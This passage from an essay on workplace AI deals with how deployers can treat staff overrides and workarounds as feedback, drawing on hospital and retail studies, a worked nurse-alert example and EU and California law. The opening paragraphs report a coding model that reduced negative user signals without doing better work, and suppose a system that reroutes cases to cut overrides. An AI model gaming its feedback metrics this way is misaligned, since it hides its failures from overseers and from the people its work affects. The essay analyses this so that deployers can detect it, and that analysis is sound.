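Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in simulated training, because real users want their tasks done and will react if the model fails to do them. Each trick then works like a bug report. The argument is partly convincing, but users' reactions alone did not correct the excess of questions. Someone also had to monitor a measure that was not part of the reward.

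### How far this carries over to workplaces

Cursor's account shows that a model trained on people's reactions can reduce negative signals without doing better work. The account comes from the company, covers two incidents, and gives few details of how large they were or how long they lasted. Programmers can also reject a suggestion with no risk to their jobs and often find out within minutes whether the code works, whereas a nurse or caseworker may be afraid to object and may never learn how the case turned out.

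Most of the workplace systems described so far could not behave like Composer. Avola applies fixed rules, and people revised ICE's tool by hand. There seems to be no published case of a workplace system trained by reinforcement learning that learned on its own to suppress staff's overrides. Hospitals and benefits offices also produce far less data than Cursor, whose Tab model handled over 400 million requests a day, so they would probably update their systems more slowly and have more time to notice if one did.

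The risk grows if a system is rewarded when staff accept its recommendations and also controls which cases each person sees. Suppose software divides 1,000 recommendations equally between two clerks. One overrides 20 percent of hers and the other 5 percent, for a total of 125 overrides. If the software learns to send 300 of the first clerk's cases to the second, the total will fall to 80, even though the recommendations themselves haven't changed.

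A system could get a similar result by handing difficult cases back without a recommendation, much as Composer asked questions instead of editing. ICE's tool did this by design whenever it left the decision to the supervisor. Staff might welcome the extra discretion, but the deployer would have fewer overrides to examine in the cases where the system was weakest.

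## How deployers can treat workarounds as feedback

A deployer that wants to hear about workarounds can send managers to watch the work and ask staff what gets in their way. Tucker and Edmondson recommended such visits, and many American and British hospitals make them. But *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2013) found that the visits can leave nurses with a lower opinion of their hospital's efforts to improve.

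### Why asking about problems is not enough

Tucker and Singer drew a random sample of 92 American hospitals and randomly chose 24 to run a programme of visits for 18 months from January 2005. The rest served as controls. In each round, up to four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the head of nursing, visited one work area for 30 minutes to two hours. Each manager was supposed to watch a different part of the work. About half the areas also held a meeting where staff could raise safety concerns. Managers and staff then decided which problems to tackle. Twenty hospitals completed the programme (the paper's abstract gives 19) and reported 1,245 problems.

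Before and after the programme, nurses rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that quality and safety were improving. The average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the 56 work areas that had the programme and stayed at 3.8 in 138 similar areas at control hospitals. After adjusting for differences between hospitals and areas, Tucker and Singer estimated that the programme lowered the score by 0.17 points, with a standard error of 0.08.

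The effect on nurses' opinions was small, and only 39 percent of staff answered the second survey. The hospitals refused to share their data on safety incidents, so the study cannot show whether patients were worse off. The average area took some action on 11 of the 19 problems it identified, so managers had not simply ignored what they heard.

Results varied widely between areas, apparently because of what happened after the visits. At one hospital, the chief operating officer saw that the medication room was too small for two nurses to work in at once, and the hospital moved it to a larger room. Nurses' ratings there rose from 3.6 to 4.7. In an emergency department elsewhere, a manager spent a whole staff meeting collecting scores for each problem's severity and frequency. The department solved none of the problems, and its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0. At another hospital, a safety committee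 first had to decide which problems mattered most. Its safety officer said that asking staff about problems without resolving them created "a bone of contention".

The statistical results support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Ratings improved more in areas where a larger share of the solved problems were easy enough for staff to fix within 30 days. They also improved more where senior managers took responsibility for a larger share of the problems. Solving the problems with the highest scores for severity and frequency made no detectable difference.

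Tucker and Singer appear to overstate the size of these effects. They equate a 27-percentage-point rise in the share of easy problems with a one-point gain in the rating, but their coefficient implies a gain of about 0.27 points. The comparison of easy and severe problems also covers only 24 areas, which were not randomly assigned to either approach. Good management may explain both why a department fixes small problems quickly and why its nurses are content.

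In the Harvard School of Public Health's *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals* (2014), Tucker advises hospitals to act on the problems they already know about instead of collecting reports they cannot deal with. A deployer following this advice might open a reporting channel on one ward and add more wards only once it can keep up with the reports.

### Prevent, redesign, adopt or ignore

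Once a deployer knows about a workaround, it has to decide what to do. Beerepoot and van de Weerd, who studied workarounds in hospitals, proposed four options in 2018. Van de Weerd, Vollers and colleagues (2019), in *Workarounds in Retail Work Systems*, then tried these options at a Dutch supermarket chain. They interviewed and observed 12 team managers at four stores and found 29 workarounds. A survey of 292 team managers confirmed that people in other stores used them too. For each workaround, the researchers chose an option based on what the interviewees thought best:

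| Option | What it involves | Number chosen | Example | Survey respondents who used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop the workaround and keep the procedure | 1 | Looking up a product number in a different app before ordering | 236 |
| Redesign | Change the procedure or the software | 11 | Picking a random category for a helpdesk question because none fits | 163 |
| Adopt | Accept the workaround and encourage it | 7 | Writing shift reports in Google Drive instead of the chain's own app | 72 |
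| Ignore | Leave everything as it is | 10 | Using the authorisation app to find staff codes | 210 |

Six of the workarounds were essential, meaning that team managers thought they could not finish the task without them. The researchers chose redesign for five of these. The sixth was the search for product numbers. The ordering app could already find them, but its manual did not explain how, so one team manager suggested adding an explanation.

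Prevention could mean adding it to the manual, which would be a response, or just blocking the other app, which would be suppression. Adoption can also be either a response or co-optation.

Ignoring a harmless workaround is sensible when the software is rigid, but an adaptive system may learn from it. If the chain trained a model to sort helpdesk questions, for example, it would learn meaningless patterns from the random categories.

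The people who judged these workarounds were the ones who used them, which may be why they wanted to prevent only one. Van de Weerd and colleagues accept that senior managers or software developers might have chosen differently. The study did not test whether any of the remedies worked. A store could prevent, adopt or ignore a workaround by itself, but only headquarters could redesign the software, so a store manager might live with a fault that headquarters ought to repair. Hospitals would have reason to prevent more workarounds than supermarkets do, because giving a patient the wrong drug does more harm than putting a shift report in the wrong place.

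### A procedure for handling deviations

No published study seems to have tested a complete procedure for learning from deviations. Research supports some of the steps below, and the others are only inferred from what is known about how staff and systems behave.

1. Record the deviation and the reason for it, in a place where staff are already working. Rubins and colleagues' comparison of override boxes and feedback links supports this. Workarounds that leave no trace need another method, such as watching a few shifts.

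2. Keep these records apart from discipline. Bernstein's factory workers hid good methods partly because they feared blame, but none of the research described here tests whether such a separation makes staff more open. In practice, it would mean that the people who read the reasons do not appraise the staff who gave them, and that they remove names before passing anything on. The deployer should say in advance which acts it will not protect, such as theft.

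3. Have a named person look into the case, someone with the power to get the system changed. Tucker's laboratory experiment supports making this person easy to reach. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, describe the opposite situation through a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences. She spends a week looking for someone who can override the scheduling software, finds nobody, and works a shift she had asked not to work.

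4. Judge the system and the worker separately, since both can be wrong. The reviewer can compare the stated reason with records, professional guidelines and what happened later. A study of 116 staff at two hospitals, described in the University of Groningen's *Digital workarounds* (2026), suggests judging a workaround by whether it serves the organisation's purpose, whether or not it follows the software. A doctor who enters a random billing code to get on with a consultation, and never corrects it, fails this test because the hospital won't be paid properly.

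5. Choose a remedy, and make the quick repairs straight away. This follows Tucker and Singer's results, with the caveat that they are correlations. It is also only reasonable that a fault that could kill someone should not wait behind ten easy ones.

6. Tell staff what happened to their report, including when the answer is no.

7. Measure outcomes as well as the override rate, and check some of the cases in which staff accepted the system's advice. The case for this is mostly arithmetic, as in the earlier 1,000-case example.

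8. Have a person approve any retraining on deviations. Otherwise a system could come to copy staff decisions that nobody has checked, as apparently happened with the US immigration tool.

A study of university tutors supports both telling staff what came of their feedback and approving changes. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight tutors who spent three months overseeing an AI assistant that 159 statistics students used for exercises. Each tutor had to comment on at least five of the assistant's conversations a week. After six weeks, the tutors' biggest concern was that they could not tell whether their comments had any effect.

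In the ninth week, the researchers turned the tutors' most common complaints into new instructions for the assistant, telling it to keep explanations short and give less away in its hints. One tutor mentioned noticing the change, but at the end of the study the tutors were still unsure whether their work mattered. A single round of improvements was evidently not enough to reassure them, and showing each tutor which comments had led to which change might have helped.

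The lecturer had decided to check the quality of the comments before feeding any directly into the system. This caution seems justified, because the tutors had no shared view of how the assistant should behave. One tutor realised they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. The study is small, and the tutors were assigned to review the system rather than working around it, but a hospital that collected comments from hundreds of nurses would probably face more disagreement.

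### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a hospital uses a machine-learning model to warn nurses that a patient is getting worse and needs a doctor. On one surgical ward, the model produces 400 alerts in a month, and nurses override 240 of them (60 percent). They can type a short note with each override, and several write "old BP" or "rechecked, fine".

The comments go to a safety nurse and a data analyst, neither of whom appraises the ward's staff. They take a random sample of 60 overridden alerts and 40 accepted ones, compare each with the patient's record, and spend two mornings on the ward. They see nurses write blood pressures on paper and type them in at the end of the round, because the ward has only one working computer. The software treats the time of typing as the time of measurement. A low reading from eight o'clock can therefore trigger an alert at half past nine, after the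 nurse has measured again and found the pressure normal.

| Finding | In the sample | Estimate for the month |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden, reading out of date | 36 of 60 | 144 |
| Overridden, pressure low but normal for that patient | 12 of 60 | 48 |
| Overridden, patient did need a doctor | 12 of 60 | 48 |
| Accepted, reading out of date | 10 of 40 | 40 |
| Accepted, alert correct | 30 of 40 | 120 |

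The nurses were right in four out of five overrides. The estimates are rough, and the number of overrides in which the patient needed a doctor could plausibly be from about 25 to 70.

The reviewers also look for alerts that came too late, which they can't find by studying overrides. Eight patients went from the ward to intensive care that month. For three of them, an abnormal reading had been on paper for more than an hour before anyone typed it in. The nurses' workaround had delayed real alerts as well as causing false ones.

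Within a week, the hospital adds a field for the time of measurement and has the software disregard any reading that a newer one has replaced. It also lets doctors set a different limit for patients whose blood pressure is always low. Tablets for entering readings at the bedside will take three months to arrive, and the head of nursing takes responsibility for getting them. Until then, nurses may continue the safe part of the workaround, keeping normal readings on paper, but must type in abnormal ones at once because delaying those is dangerous. The ward also discusses a few of the mistaken overrides without naming anyone.

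Two weeks later, a notice tells the nurses which of their comments exposed the fault, what has changed and when the tablets are due.

If the repairs work perfectly and the nurses otherwise behave as before, the 184 out-of-date alerts and the 48 for patients with naturally low pressure disappear. That leaves 168 alerts a month, of which nurses override 48, or 29 percent. The override rate has halved, but every remaining override is a mistake, and just as many patients as before are not getting a doctor when they need one. The hospital therefore also tracks how soon a doctor sees each patient who gets worse, and how long abnormal readings take to reach the software.

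The supplier offers to retrain the model every month on the nurses' reactions. Retraining on the original month's data would have treated all 240 overrides as false alarms and all 160 accepted alerts as correct. Those labels would have been wrong in 88 of the 400 cases (22 percent): 48 overrides where the patient needed a doctor and 40 accepted alerts based on old readings. The doctor in charge of the system refuses the offer and approves retraining only on corrected measurement times and the patients' later outcomes, and only after a test on past cases.

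### What the law requires

Most of the European AI Act's duties for deployers have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those employers use to manage staff, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The later date covers medical devices, according to the National Law Review, so the rules may not apply to a hospital's alert software until then. High-risk systems already in use by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

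Deployers must already take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who use these systems, according to the Data Protection Report (2026). Before the July amendment softened this duty, deployers had to ensure that staff were sufficiently AI-literate.

Once the high-risk rules take effect, deployers will have to do much of the procedure above. The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires them to monitor the system and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and stop using the system.

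That wording doesn't fit workarounds well. In the invented hospital, the instructions might well have required nurses to enter readings immediately. The fault would then have appeared only because nurses departed from the instructions, and the hospital might have no duty to stop using the system. It would still have to monitor the software, but the automatic logs would not show the paper notes.

Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers authority and support, but it does not forbid disciplining staff who override a system. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) requires companies that organise work through apps to appoint people who can override automated decisions, and forbids dismissing or disciplining them for doing that job. This protection covers only these appointed overseers, so a courier who ignores the app's route cannot rely on it. Every two years, the companies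 must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. The directive gives member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

California came close to protecting care workers in general. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote AB 2575, told Capitol Weekly that these workers were in a "double bind" because they could be blamed if they followed a faulty system and risked retaliation if they overrode it. Her bill would have banned retaliation and stopped the companies that make or use such a system from escaping liability by arguing that a worker should have overridden it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

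Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. He signed two others, AB 1979 and SB 503. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) concludes that professional judgment stays with clinicians but they gained no protection for disagreeing with an algorithm. Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026) reports that Newsom also signed limits on using AI to dismiss, overrule or monitor workers.

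Unions can negotiate protections that legislators have not passed. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won rules on AI in their new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). A union contract could ban discipline for good-faith overrides and make it harder for a hospital to break a promise to keep override data out of disciplinary files.

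### Objections

This work takes skilled people's time. If each of the 100 cases in the invented example takes 15 minutes, reviewing them takes 25 hours. Two people spending two four-hour mornings each on the ward adds 16 hours, for a total of 41. The repairs remove 232 unnecessary alerts a month, which saves about 19 hours if each alert wastes five minutes. At that rate, the time saved exceeds the staff time spent after a little over two months, not counting the software changes and the tablets. Reviewing a rarely used system might take more time than it ever saves, and a deployer can reasonably leave harmless workarounds in such a system alone.

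Staff privacy is harder to protect. Call-centre nurses already complain that monitoring tools put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety, according to The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026). Recording their workarounds could make this worse. A deployer can limit the intrusion by using logs it already keeps, sampling cases instead of following individuals, and deleting names once it closes a case. But on a night shift with three nurses, everyone will know who wrote a comment about a workaround. A new manager may also break the previous manager's promises.

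Some staff will use the channel for their own ends. A warehouse picker might call a route unsafe because it lowers her rate, and nurses might learn which reasons get a tiresome alert removed. Reviewers can check a claim about a patient against the record, but "no time" is much harder to verify. Reviewers can at least avoid removing an alert just because many people complain about it. Managers also have a reason to discourage reporting if their own bosses treat few reports as a sign of a good ward. Even honest people give false answers when a form is badly designed, as happened with the supermarket's helpdesk categories.

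A reporting channel without punishment could also make dangerous workarounds seem acceptable. If a nurse reports a taped barcode and nothing happens to her, colleagues may conclude that the hospital permits taped barcodes, and new nurses will copy them. The hospital can avoid this by stopping the practice without punishing the nurse. It can thank her for the report, remove the taped barcode the same day and order better wristbands. When it adopts a workaround, it can write down where the workaround is allowed, who is responsible for it and when someone will review it.

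Even so, the nurse who reported the taped barcode has lost her quickest way of giving a drug on time, and she may not report the next workaround. The hospital therefore needs to give her a usable alternative the day it removes the copy, such as a ward printer for replacement wristbands.
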